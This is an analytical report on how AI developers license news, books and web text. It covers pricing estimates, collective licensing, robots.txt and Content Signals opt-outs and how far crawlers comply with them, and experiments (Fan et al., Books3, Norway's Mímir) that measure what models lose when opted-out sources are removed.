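It is less clear what Meta's deals cover. In December 2025 Meta signed seven multi-year agreements with publishers including CNN, Fox News and USA Today, and Davies reports that it has since added Condé Nast for an undisclosed sum. Davies describes the 2025 deals as a way to incorporate the publishers' content into Llama, which could mean training, display or both. An executive at People Inc., another of the publishers, called its contract an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". But the business reason Davies gives is about answering users' questions. Meta is launching its assistant, Muse, in more countries,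 and each launch brings new users who ask about local news and sport.

In November 2026, Yahoo became the first customer of a new collective licence for publishers' content. Deck (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that payments depend on how the content is used. A publisher might receive less when a product only checks a fact against its article than when the product displays detailed results and names the publisher. This pricing is possible because a chatbot can record every article it retrieves, whereas a trained model has no record of which documents influenced a given sentence.

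Some publishers want customers as well as money. Yelp's deal with OpenAI includes a button for requesting a quote, so someone who asks ChatGPT for a plumber can become a sales lead for Yelp. A training licence can't offer this, because a model trained on reviews of plumbers can answer without sending the user to Yelp.

The law may also give developers more reason to pay to display text, as the Advocate General's opinion in the *Like Company* case suggested. Sag adds that answers based on retrieved text often quote or closely paraphrase it, which is more likely to infringe copyright than training a model on the same text.

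AI developers pay news publishers more for current information to use in answers than for text to train on. If the AP ended its contract, Claude might lose its live election data, but it would write and reason as well as before. A developer that can't afford any display licences could still train a strong model, though its chatbot would be worse at answering questions about the day's news. Large news deals are therefore weak evidence that publishers' archives matter much to what a model learns.

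### Why a book's price does not extend to the web

Applying a price that someone has paid to a whole training corpus can be misleading. As an illustration only, a book of 130,000 tokens licensed at $5,000 costs about 4 cents a token. At that rate, the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3 would cost about $580 billion.

No market would price all text at HarperCollins's rate. That rate applies to selected non-fiction titles, and the buyer presumably chose books it particularly wanted. A 100-token forum comment would cost almost $4 at the same rate, although removing it from the training data would hardly change the model. Its author would also compete with millions of people who could supply something similar, most of whom posted their comments for free.

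Demand would also change. A developer facing a bill of $580 billion would drop most of the web, train on the remaining text several times and generate more text with other models. The total applies a price paid for a small quantity of text to more text than anyone would buy at that price.

The book rate of 4 cents a token doesn't fit news either. Sag cites an estimate that The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write Llama 3's training data, which implies that it publishes about 47 million tokens a year. At the book rate, a year of the Times would cost around $2 million. News Corp owns several newspapers, but even if it published ten times as much as the Times, it would earn less than $20 million a year at this rate, and OpenAI reportedly pays it $50 million. The comparison is rough because the contract may cover old articles as well as new ones. The difference would also make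 sense if OpenAI is paying for paywall access and the right to show summaries.

### What it would cost to have the data written

Another approach is to estimate a text's cost from the work that went into writing it, instead of from market prices. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what developers would have to pay people to write their training data from scratch. They assume that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel would cost about $150.

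They apply this to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and conclude that the data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. They put the data for DeepSeek-V3 at 6,000 times its training cost, well outside that range. They also compare the cost of the data with annual revenue at ten organisations that train models. The data would cost more than 10% of revenue at eight of them and more than all of their revenue at three.

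The assumptions about speed and pay are chosen to keep the estimate low. Thirty words a minute is a slow typing speed, but it leaves no time for thinking, research or editing. In a check against the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the method gives a value of $85,560. The publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing, nearly 400 times as much.

Other assumptions push the estimate up. The method charges each developer the full cost of writing the pages it trains on, even when other developers train on the same pages. But most of this text already exists, and people wrote it for other reasons. A newspaper, for example, has already earned money from its articles through sales and advertising, so a licence fee doesn't need to cover the reporter's whole salary. The method also gives a word of boilerplate the same value as a word of original research.

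Kandpal and Raffel's estimate also holds the amount of data fixed, although developers that had to pay for data would buy less of it. They cite research showing that a model can train on the same data four times with little loss in quality, and they suggest future research on how best to divide a budget between buying data and training on it. Their revenue comparison is also out of date, because the leading AI companies now earn many times what they did in 2024.

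At their hourly rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would cost about $24 billion, a twenty-fourth of what the book licence implied. Both methods are defensible, but they disagree too much for either to reliably forecast what a market would charge. The estimate still shows that a corpus contains far more human work than developers have paid for. Kandpal and Raffel conclude that developers ought to pay, though they also present the objection that a programmer who earns a promotion after reading a blog post owes its author nothing.

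### Whether licensing can cover the web

Even at low prices, somebody has to find the owners and pay them. Sag argues that this makes licensing impossible at the scale of the web. A few large owners, such as Condé Nast, hold enough material to be worth negotiating with, but together they have only a tiny part of what a large model needs. Nobody manages the rights to most of the rest, and each page is worth almost nothing to a developer.

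The usual answer is collective licensing, in which an organisation grants permission for many owners at once and divides the money among them. This works in music, where the US composers' society ASCAP sells blanket licences and uses data on which songs get played to decide who receives what. It pays members by direct deposit once they have earned at least $1, or by cheque once they have earned at least $100. Sag thinks an equivalent for AI training would fail because nobody can reliably trace how much each document contributed to a model, so the organisation would have to divide the money equally among everyone who had ever posted anything.

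If AI companies paid $1 billion a year into a fund for 500 million people, each person would be due $2. Checking one person's identity or settling one ownership dispute would probably cost more than that. Samuelson predicts in her lecture slides, *Generative AI* (2025), that such costs "would likely swamp payouts".

Samuelson argues that professional works can be hard to license too. Many authors signed contracts with their publishers long before anyone thought of AI training, so it is often unclear whether the author or the publisher can sell the training rights. A developer that pays the wrong one still carries the legal risk. US owners who set prices together might also need an exemption from competition law.

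Past attempts to create collective licences are also discouraging. In the 2000s, Google, authors and publishers proposed to settle a lawsuit over book scanning by creating one. Google would have paid $60 a book, and a registry would have distributed 63% of the revenue from selling access to rights holders. The court rejected the settlement. The US Copyright Office later proposed a licence with a similar purpose, and most responses were negative.

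Collective licensing has some working examples. The Swedish society STIM announced a licence for training on music in September 2025, and the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States and the Copyright Licensing Agency in Britain have announced licences of their own, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. A society that already knows its members can administer licences cheaply. Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* reports that Britain's Publishers' Licensing Services keeps a little over 5% of the money it handles, and that its members remain free to make their own deals.

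Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, call collective management societies "uniquely equipped" to help owners earn money from AI. The Copyright Clearance Center published their paper and sells collective licences, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Samuelson doubts that the Center and similar organisations hold the rights needed for deals on the scale of AI training. They also lack the data itself, which is one reason developers go directly to publishers. Collective licences for AI training remain rare in the EU.

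Technology could lower some of the costs. A group of technologists and web publishers launched Real Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a site state its terms in a form that software can read. An associated collective negotiates and collects royalties, so a developer can deal with a single organisation, as Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* explains. This helps only with sites whose owners sign up, and the owners of billions of pages never will.

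The two sides would disagree much less if they specified which text they mean. Sag is persuasive about the web as a whole, where the owners are unknown and each would receive a tiny sum. His argument is much weaker for books, journals and newspapers, because their publishers are identifiable and many already belong to a collecting society. His point about tracing concerns training and doesn't apply to display, where the chatbot's own records can show which works it used, much as a list of songs played does for music. Collective licences are therefore most likely to succeed for professional work that chatbots retrieve, which is the kind of licence Yahoo has bought.

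Samuelson's 2026 paper in PNAS, as summarised in *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), finds that large publishers may manage to negotiate licences, but individual authors face such high transaction costs that collective licensing is infeasible without some intervention. Paying individual authors would probably take legislation, and Samuelson considers payments set by statute and levies on commercial AI products.

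Extended collective licensing, one possible intervention, lets a collecting society license works by owners who never joined it. In the EU, this would clash with the text and data mining exception. Wolters Kluwer points out that a developer needs a licence only if the owner has opted out of that exception, so the extended licence could cover only works whose owners had already opted out. Those owners would have to opt out again to stay out of the licence.

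With a levy, nobody has to find the owners of the works until the money is shared out. If a developer owes the same percentage of its revenue whatever it trains on, adding or leaving out a book doesn't change what it owes. The levy could raise the cost of AI products and pay some authors, but unlike a licence price, it would give developers no reason to choose one source over another.

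## Counting what opt-outs take out of a corpus

A developer needs a licence only for text it can't lawfully copy for free, and in the European Union that depends largely on whether the owner has opted out. Published estimates of the share of owners who have opted out range from less than 1% to 60%, mostly because researchers count different things. Counting websites, for example, gives a corner shop the same weight as a national newspaper, which supplies far more text. An opt-out also removes text from a corpus only if the crawler obeys it and the developer has no other copy.

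### How a website opts out

Most opt-outs are lines in robots.txt. To refuse GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI, a site's owner writes one line naming the crawler and a second, "Disallow: /", that covers every page. OpenAI also runs OAI-SearchBot for its search index and ChatGPT-User for pages that a user asks about, so a site can refuse training and still appear in ChatGPT's answers. Owners have to know the crawlers' names, and some get them wrong. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found in *Consent in Crisis* that 4.5% of websites refused Anthropic's crawler under names the company says aren't its own, without blocking its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

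Content Signals, which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, let a website refuse a particular use of its content rather than particular crawlers by name. The line "Content-Signal: ai-train=no" in robots.txt refuses training by anyone, and *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) notes that a site can set separate preferences for search and for use in AI answers. The TDM (text and data mining) Reservation Protocol puts the refusal in a separate file, in the header a server sends with each page, or in the page itself. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the protocol can cover a single page or file, whereas Content Signals apply to a whole site. Few websites use the protocol. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) found that it was the main method for at most 1.73% of opt-outs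 in any of the five European countries studied.

Owners can also write a refusal into their terms of service, but counts of these refusals differ widely. Longpre and colleagues found that terms of service restricted 45% of the tokens in C4, a training corpus that Google built from a 2019 web crawl, while robots.txt restricted about 5%. Lawenda found opt-outs in the terms of fewer than 0.1% of sites. Lawenda looked only for refusals of text and data mining or AI training, whereas Longpre and colleagues included terms that forbid crawling of any kind, so the 45% doesn't mean that the owners of nearly half of C4 have objected to AI.

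To count opt-outs in robots.txt, a researcher downloads the file from every site on a list and checks whether it refuses known AI crawlers access to the whole site. Counting how often a crawler's name appears would be misleading, because sites also name crawlers to allow them. *terms.txt* (2026), citing Cloudflare's data, reports that GPTBot is both the AI crawler that sites most often refuse and the one they most often explicitly allow.

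How much text a developer loses also depends on which crawlers sites refuse. Longpre and colleagues treat a site as restricted if it fully refuses any one of several organisations. In April 2024, the largest sites in C4 closed 25.9% of their tokens to OpenAI's crawlers, 13.3% to Anthropic's and Common Crawl's, 9.8% to Google's AI crawler and 4.1% to Meta's. The share of text counted as restricted can therefore be much larger than the loss to any single developer.

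### Sites, popular sites and tokens

In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3,445,751 working sites in Germany, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. The share that had opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Sites on Tranco, a worldwide popularity ranking, opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% had opted out.

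In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found the same pattern worldwide. They also looked at FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages that a model has rated as educational. The table compares their figures with Lawenda's and the older ones from Longpre and colleagues.

| Unit | Share opting out | Date | Source |
|---|---:|---|---|
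| Working sites in five countries | 0.70–3.82% | October 2026 | Lawenda |
| Random sample of sites in three training corpora | 3.4% | April 2024 | Longpre and colleagues |
| The 2,000 sites with the most tokens in each corpus | 26.5% | April 2024 | Longpre and colleagues |
| All tokens in those corpora | 5.0–6.6% | April 2024 | Longpre and colleagues |
| Top million sites, refusing GPTBot | 10.6% | September 2025 | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
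| Top thousand sites, refusing GPTBot | 25.2% | September 2025 | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024, now closed to Common Crawl | Over 20% | August 2025 | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |

These figures can all be true because large sites opt out often, but most of the text comes from millions of smaller sites that rarely do. Suppose the 2,000 largest sites supply a tenth of a corpus's tokens, and the sites that opt out are of average size within each group. The corpus would then lose 0.1 × 26.5% + 0.9 × 3.4%, or about 5.7%, of its tokens, which is within the range that Longpre and colleagues estimated for whole corpora.

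A developer that only needs a large volume of text therefore loses little, but one that wants well-edited or educational text could lose a share several times as large. This makes the FineWeb-Edu figure the most worrying in the table, although the sites' owners opted out after Common Crawl had already collected the text.

Lawenda's country figures are probably too low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites that refuse it rarely get onto the lists. Lawenda measured the effect in Slovakia, where the national registry publishes every domain name. In a random sample of 10,000 Slovak domains, 4.30% of the working sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on the Common Crawl list, so the list understated the opt-out rate by about a third. The difference came from sites that refuse Common Crawl's crawler, which made up 2.75% of the sites missing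 from the list but 0.35% of those on it.

This bias should be smaller in the 2024 figures, since the crawls behind those corpora ended before most sites began refusing AI crawlers.

### Who sets the opt-out

Many site owners did not write their own opt-outs. Lawenda compared each robots.txt file with the standard files that e-commerce platforms and hosting companies generate for their customers. These defaults accounted for 15% to 78% of opt-outs, depending on the country.

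The Czech Republic had the highest share, almost entirely because of Shoptet, a platform for online shops whose default setting allows search engines but refuses AI training. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found that the refusal appeared on 23 between mid-August and mid-September 2026. A single software release therefore probably produced most of the country's opt-outs within a few weeks. Without Shoptet's file, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to Germany's.

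Most website owners leave their platform's AI-training setting at its default. When a platform refuses AI training by default, 60% to 95% of its sites carry the refusal. When owners have to switch it on themselves, at most 2.1% do. Only 0.19% of working sites built with Squarespace, a website builder, use its option to refuse AI crawlers. These figures are weak evidence of what owners want, since many may not know the setting exists. EU law is also unclear on whether a platform's default counts as the owner's decision.

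The number of opted-out sites can rise sharply with little effect on a training corpus. If every Shoptet shop disappeared from web archives, a developer would mainly lose product descriptions, which other shops often repeat. The loss would be more noticeable in Czech or Slovak than in English, because there is less text in those languages to replace what was lost.

### Which news sites opt out

News publishers refuse AI crawlers far more often than most other site owners, and reputable publishers refuse them most often. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news sources, to compare 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. In May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the shares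 were 23% and 4.6%. The sites' popularity alone did not explain the gap.

These percentages cover only sites that have a robots.txt file, and misinformation sites are less likely to have one. Among all working sites, 6.7% of misinformation sites and 57.8% of the others refuse at least one AI crawler. If a developer dropped every site that refuses one, misinformation sites would rise from 17% of the sample to 31%.

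That calculation overstates the likely effect on a real corpus. It counts sites instead of text, and a developer only has to respect refusals of its own crawler. Developers also filter web pages for quality before training, and some have licensed news. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, Le Monde and several other newspapers admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals but refuse everyone else's. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues studied which sites ask crawlers to stay away. They did not examine any training corpora, so their results don't show what models were trained on.

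Their other test suggests that misinformation sites are less open than their robots.txt files imply. A server can refuse a crawler even if the site's robots.txt doesn't mention it. When the researchers requested each site's home page as ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. When they used Anthropic-AI, another name that many sites block, the shares were 18.0% and 10.2%. The gap between the two kinds of site is much smaller for this kind of blocking than in robots.txt, and for ClaudeBot it disappears.

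Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes. The share of tokens from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. That is a large relative drop in a very small part of the corpus, and they don't show that opt-outs caused it. They also report that text from strongly partisan sites grew by 12% to 55%, depending on the period and how they classify the sites.

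The share of FineWeb that scored as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, which doesn't suggest a general decline in quality. However, the score doesn't measure accuracy, so it could miss a shift from reliable to unreliable news. On present evidence, opt-outs may be making reputable news scarcer in web corpora, but there is no sign that they are making the rest of the text worse.

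### From a declared opt-out to missing text

The share of text a developer loses is roughly the share that opts out, multiplied by how often its crawler obeys and by the share of that text it can't get elsewhere. Suppose sites that refuse a crawler publish 20% of the new articles a developer wants. If the crawler always obeys but half of those articles also appear on other sites it can use, the developer loses 10% of the new articles. It loses none of the older articles it has already stored.

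The training crawlers of the leading US developers appear to comply when a site's robots.txt file bars them completely. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the file on a busy website run by their university and recorded what crawlers did. For two weeks the file barred most crawlers from the entire site, so a compliant one would fetch only robots.txt. GPTBot and ClaudeBot complied completely. Only 20% of requests complied from PerplexityBot, run by the AI search company Perplexity, and only 3% from Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance. Of the 47 crawlers in this test, 15 never checked the file.

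*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) similarly found that GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's crawler obeyed robots.txt and Bytespider did not. Of 23 third-party crawlers, 20 never fetched the file. An opt-out therefore takes more text from a developer that obeys it than from one that doesn't. It can also be hard to tell which crawler ignored an opt-out, because Kim and colleagues found signs that some crawlers had used another crawler's name.

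**Copies held by search engines.** A chatbot can get a website's text through a search engine's crawler. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from March and April 2026 on 20 websites about invented people and companies. The sites gave each visiting crawler slightly different facts, so a chatbot's answer showed which crawler had supplied the text. For example, one crawler might read that a person came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. Ten of the 18 chatbots that returned information from the sites repeated facts served only to search engine crawlers. Claude's answers, for instance, contained facts given to the crawler of Brave, a separate search company.

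The researchers then took half the sites offline and used robots.txt to refuse all crawlers on the other half. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots continued to return content from both groups. Only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped in both cases. The chatbots may not have broken any rule, since search engines had copied the pages before the refusal. An owner who wants to stop chatbots from getting pages this way may have to remove the site from search engines altogether. The tests measured what chatbots retrieve for their answers, not what developers use for training.

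Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and can stop a crawler's request before it reaches the site. A count of robots.txt files misses this kind of blocking. In July 2025, Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025) announced that the company would now block AI crawlers by default unless they pay. Lawenda describes the policy slightly differently, as a question Cloudflare asks the owners of new domains.

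Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots between July 1 and early December 2025, according to the blog post *Cloudflare* (2025). That is about 2.7 billion a day, more than the number of pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl. The total probably includes many repeated attempts to fetch the same pages, so it doesn't measure how much text developers lost.

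In July, The Next Web (2026) reported that Cloudflare's new default blocks AI from content that earns money unless the owner opts in. Since September 15, owners have been able to set separate rules for search, training and AI agents that carry out tasks for users. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* explains that a crawler with several purposes gets the strictest of the rules that apply to it. A publisher that refuses training would therefore also block Googlebot, which Google uses for both search and AI training. Many publishers will presumably make an exception to protect their search ranking, which would leave Google with text that other developers can't collect.

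A robots.txt opt-out doesn't cover copies of a work on other websites. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) calls it a "leaky solution" because it stops only direct scraping. If a newspaper refuses GPTBot but another site reprints its article, OpenAI can still collect the reprint. Hutiri and colleagues add that owners can't realistically find and opt out every copy of a work. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that text can also reach OpenAI through users. If a site refuses GPTBot but admits ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at users' request, the site's text can appear in a conversation that OpenAI later uses for training.

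Older copies weaken opt-outs even more. C4 dates from 2019, so a refusal posted in 2024 removed nothing from it. The pages in FineWeb-Edu whose owners now refuse Common Crawl also remain in that dataset. A developer would lose that fifth of the older text only if it chose to apply current opt-outs to old crawls, or if a court or regulator required it to. The loss from an opt-out therefore grows each year, as more of the text a developer wants was published after the refusal.

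### Paying to crawl

Cloudflare also lets site owners charge crawlers instead of blocking them. Under Pay Per Crawl, which it launched in July 2025, a publisher sets a price and the company behind a crawler decides whether to pay (Search Engine Roundtable, *Cloudflare To Block AI Crawlers By Default & Pay Per Crawl Model*). Stack Overflow, The Atlantic and Time were among the publishers in the launch announcement. Since June 2026, publishers have been able to vary the price by page and make some pages free (Cloudflare, *Changelog*, 2026).

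Prices that software can read could in principle solve part of the negotiation problem that makes licensing the web so expensive. An owner sets a price once, and a developer can pay for a single page without contacting anyone. A publisher could charge more for an investigation than for a weather report. But a developer with an old copy or a free substitute has little reason to pay.

A fee per crawl also works differently for training and display. A developer needs to fetch a page only once to train on it, so the fee works like a purchase price, and the publisher earns nothing more if the developer trains other models on the same copy. For display, Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* points out that a chatbot might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it.

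Cloudflare has therefore begun turning Pay Per Crawl into "Pay Per Use" in experiments with the AI companies Ceramic.ai and You.com. Ceramic's version pays publishers when their content appears in its search results. Publishers would earn from this kind of deal as long as people keep asking about their articles, but it doesn't set a price for using those articles in training.

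## Testing what a model loses when a source is removed

To measure how much opt-outs hurt a model, a developer can train models with and without the missing text and compare them. The share of a corpus that has opted out isn't enough to predict the loss, since other pages may contain the same information. Training these models is expensive, so academic researchers usually make the comparison with models far smaller than commercial ones.

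### Three designs

The most direct method is to train two models from scratch with the same settings, one on the full corpus and one on the corpus without the source, and give both the same tests. Only the data differs, so any difference in scores beyond chance comes from the source. The drawback is that each comparison takes at least two complete training runs.

Researchers can save compute by adding the source late. They train one model without the source, copy it shortly before training ends, and finish one copy with the source and the other without it, so they run only the final stretch twice. The result is only an approximation, because a model trained on medical articles only at the end may learn more or less from them than one trained on them throughout. But the test closely matches the choice developers face when deciding whether to license a small collection for midtraining.

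Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model such as GPT-4o, but they can look for cases where chance put some works into the training data and left out similar ones, then test the finished model on both. This shows only how well the model answers questions about those works. It also gives the wrong result if the selection wasn't random, for example if the works that got in were also the most famous.

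### Training with and without opted-out sites

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measures the "data compliance gap", the difference in performance between a model trained on a whole corpus and one trained only on the part whose owners haven't opted out. The gap for a given corpus depends on the test, the size of the model and how long it trains.

They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and deleted every document from sites whose robots.txt, as of January 2025, blocked any of 11 AI crawlers or all crawlers. This standard is strict because it applies new blocks to pages that Common Crawl collected years earlier. The filter removed 8% of the tokens. News, health and science sites lost the most documents, but the mix of topics in the corpus barely changed. Opt-outs have spread since, so the same experiment might now remove much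 more.

The team then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens and tested it on ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning. For a third model, they excluded both opted-out sites and 1,158 news publishers. Excluding the publishers removed roughly another 4% of the tokens. The last column below leaves out Winogrande, one of the ten tests.

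| Training data | Average of ten tests | Winogrande | Average of the other nine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole corpus | 42.5 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| Without opted-out sites or news publishers | 42.6 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

The model that respected opt-outs has a slightly higher published average than the one trained on everything. Its lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a benchmark that asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to, so guessing scores about 50. Without Winogrande, the model that respected opt-outs is 0.3 points behind. Both differences are too small to show that either model is better.

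On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the compliant model scored 32.8, and the model whose training data also excluded news publishers scored 35.1. Removing news is unlikely to make a model better at science, so a difference of about two points on one test can easily be noise.

Some of the tests could hardly have revealed a loss, because the models had not learned the skills being tested. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers to each question, all three models scored between 20 and 21 percent, about what they would get by guessing. The results are therefore good evidence that opt-outs did no large damage to a small model's simple abilities, but they provide little evidence about harder abilities.

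Losing news sites did not noticeably worsen the model's answers about political claims or facts that change over time, though Fan and colleagues had expected it to. They suggest that other sites had republished the articles or reported the same facts, and their search for copied text supports this. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with a New York Times page, and 0.267% still did after the team removed opted-out sites. Some of these documents were blogs that had reprinted whole articles. The experiment shows what happens when publishers opt out but copies of their work stay online, and a law that also removed the copies could harm models more.

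The compliant model did worse on factual questions that draw on tables, lists and databases, and on those that contain false statements written to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that medical and scientific sites supply many of the tables and that newspapers help models recognise falsehoods, but they didn't test either explanation separately.

They also used DeepSeek-R1 to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on New York Times articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 27.5% for the compliant model and 27.3% for the one without news publishers. Guessing would give 25%. The scores are in the order one would expect if the articles mattered, but the largest gap is only 16 questions. A compliant model trained for longer, on 1.7 trillion tokens, got 30.2% without the newspaper, which is higher than the score of the model trained on everything.

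### Adding medical text late in training

For the cheaper design, Fan and colleagues took compliant models and added back some of the opted-out text for the last part of training. They did this in a short run of 100 billion total tokens and a long run of 1.7 trillion. They tried news, medical sites such as WebMD and Healthline, and sites about mathematics and science. The table gives the results on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research papers, and on a test of claims about public health and science.

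| Text restored | PubMedQA, short run | PubMedQA, long run | Health and science claims, short run | Health and science claims, long run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 57.4 | 61.4 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| News | 57.2 | 61.2 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| Medical | 57.0 | 63.0 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| Mathematics and science | 56.6 | 61.6 | 41.6 | 45.6 |

In the long run, medical text raised the PubMedQA score by 1.6 points and the other score by 2.4. Fan and colleagues treat this as a noticeable compliance gap in medicine, and there is some support for that reading. The three models that got no medical text scored within 0.4 points of each other on PubMedQA, and the medical model scored clearly higher. The medical model also scored highest on the health and science claims.

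There are also good reasons for doubt. In the short training run, the same addition slightly lowered the PubMedQA score. PubMedQA's usual test set has 500 questions, so a gain of 1.6 points is eight more correct answers. In that run, adding medical text also raised the score on questions about changes to Wikipedia articles by 1.3 points, although it's hard to see how WebMD could help with those.

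Repeating the runs would settle much of this. Suppose that training the same model several times gives scores with a standard deviation of one point. Two single runs would then differ by about 1.1 points on average, even if the added text made no difference. To detect a true one-point gap with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance threshold, a team would need about 16 runs with the text and 16 without it. Few academic groups can afford that, even with small models.

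The medical sites also supplied more text than the news sites, about 10 billion tokens compared with about 1 billion. The team mixed each into a corpus of 4.5 trillion tokens in its natural proportion, so medical text made up only about 0.2% of the final phase and news about 0.02%. If the medical gain is real, it came from very little text, which suggests that a hospital software company could benefit a great deal from licensing a larger collection. The lack of any gain from news is much less informative because the model saw so little of it.

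### Pirated books and the year of publication

In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) studied commercial models using an accidental imbalance in Books3, the collection of about 196,000 pirated books. A surprising number of the books are from the early 2010s, with almost 14% published in 2013 and 2014 alone, presumably because the pirate library that supplied them was most active around then. A book from 2013 was therefore much more likely to end up in Books3 than a similar book from 2022.

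Jia and Nagaraj used the share of Books3 published in each year as an instrument. An instrument is something that affects whether a book got into the collection but, ideally, doesn't affect the model's score in any other way. They needed one because books in Books3 might be better known than those outside it, which would make a direct comparison misleading. If models score higher on books from the years that Books3 covers well, and popularity doesn't explain the difference, the likely cause is access to the text.

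One study tested six models on 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. Each model was given up to 100 short passages per book and had to fill in a name hidden in each one. In a passage from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*, for example, someone pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the correct answer is "Grover". No model averaged more than 16% correct.

Jia and Nagaraj found that a book's inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.3 for GPT-4o. These two models got only 11 to 12% of the names right on average, so the relative gains were 21 to 23%. For Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the relative gains were 7 to 9%, or just over one percentage point. They found no effect for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

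The gains were larger for obscure books. A model can learn about the characters of a famous novel from reviews, study guides and fan sites, but for a little-known novel the full text may be the only source. This is evidence from large models that a text's value depends on whether substitutes exist.

For the most popular books, the estimated effect was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. A full copy of a novel shouldn't make a model worse at recalling its characters, so publication year may affect the scores apart from whether Books3 included the book. One possible reason is that GPT-3.5's training data ends in 2021, so it would score poorly on a novel from 2022 whether or not anyone had pirated it. That would make the benefit of Books3 look larger than it was.

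Another problem probably has the opposite effect, making the comparison understate what a model loses when it has no copy of a book at all. Jia and Nagaraj needed the full text of every book to write their questions, and they got it from LibGen, another pirate library. Meta has trained models on LibGen too, so Llama may have seen many of the books that weren't in Books3.

The test is also narrow. *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* notes that earlier researchers had used the same name-filling task to detect memorisation. All six models date from 2023 or 2024 and are several generations old. The study therefore shows mainly that models of that period recalled a rare book better if they had been trained on it.

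### Norwegian, where there is less to fall back on

The Norwegian government wanted evidence for a possible scheme to compensate authors, so it asked the National Library to measure what their work contributes to language models. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting Mímir project, in which researchers trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each. The basic corpus had 40 billion words of web text, code, government documents, out-of-copyright books and other material. The extended corpus had 82 billion words, including 27 billion from books and newspapers that publishers control.

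The team trained one new model on each corpus for the same number of steps. It then repeated the comparison starting from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model trained mostly on English. It also briefly post-trained all four models on Norwegian instructions. The scores below are totals over nine skills, each marked out of 100.

| Starting point | Basic corpus | Extended corpus | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
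| New model | 414.0 | 441.8 | 6.7% |
| New model, after post-training | 445.4 | 458.4 | 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 480.3 | 483.0 | 0.6% |
| Mistral 7B, after post-training | 503.4 | 503.9 | 0.1% |

The 6.7% gain is much larger than anything in Fan and colleagues' general tests, but copyright isn't the only difference between the two corpora. The extended one is twice as large, and about 15 billion of its 42 billion extra words are web text, code and other unrestricted material, which the team added to keep the balance of languages the same. Some of the gain may come from training on more varied text and repeating it less often.

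The gain almost disappears when training starts from Mistral. De la Rosa and colleagues give two possible explanations. A model already trained on a great deal of text may benefit less from any addition, or Mistral's undisclosed training data may already have included similar material. If the first explanation is right, developers can partly make up for missing Norwegian books with English web pages. If the second is right, Mistral may already have used similar books without paying their authors.

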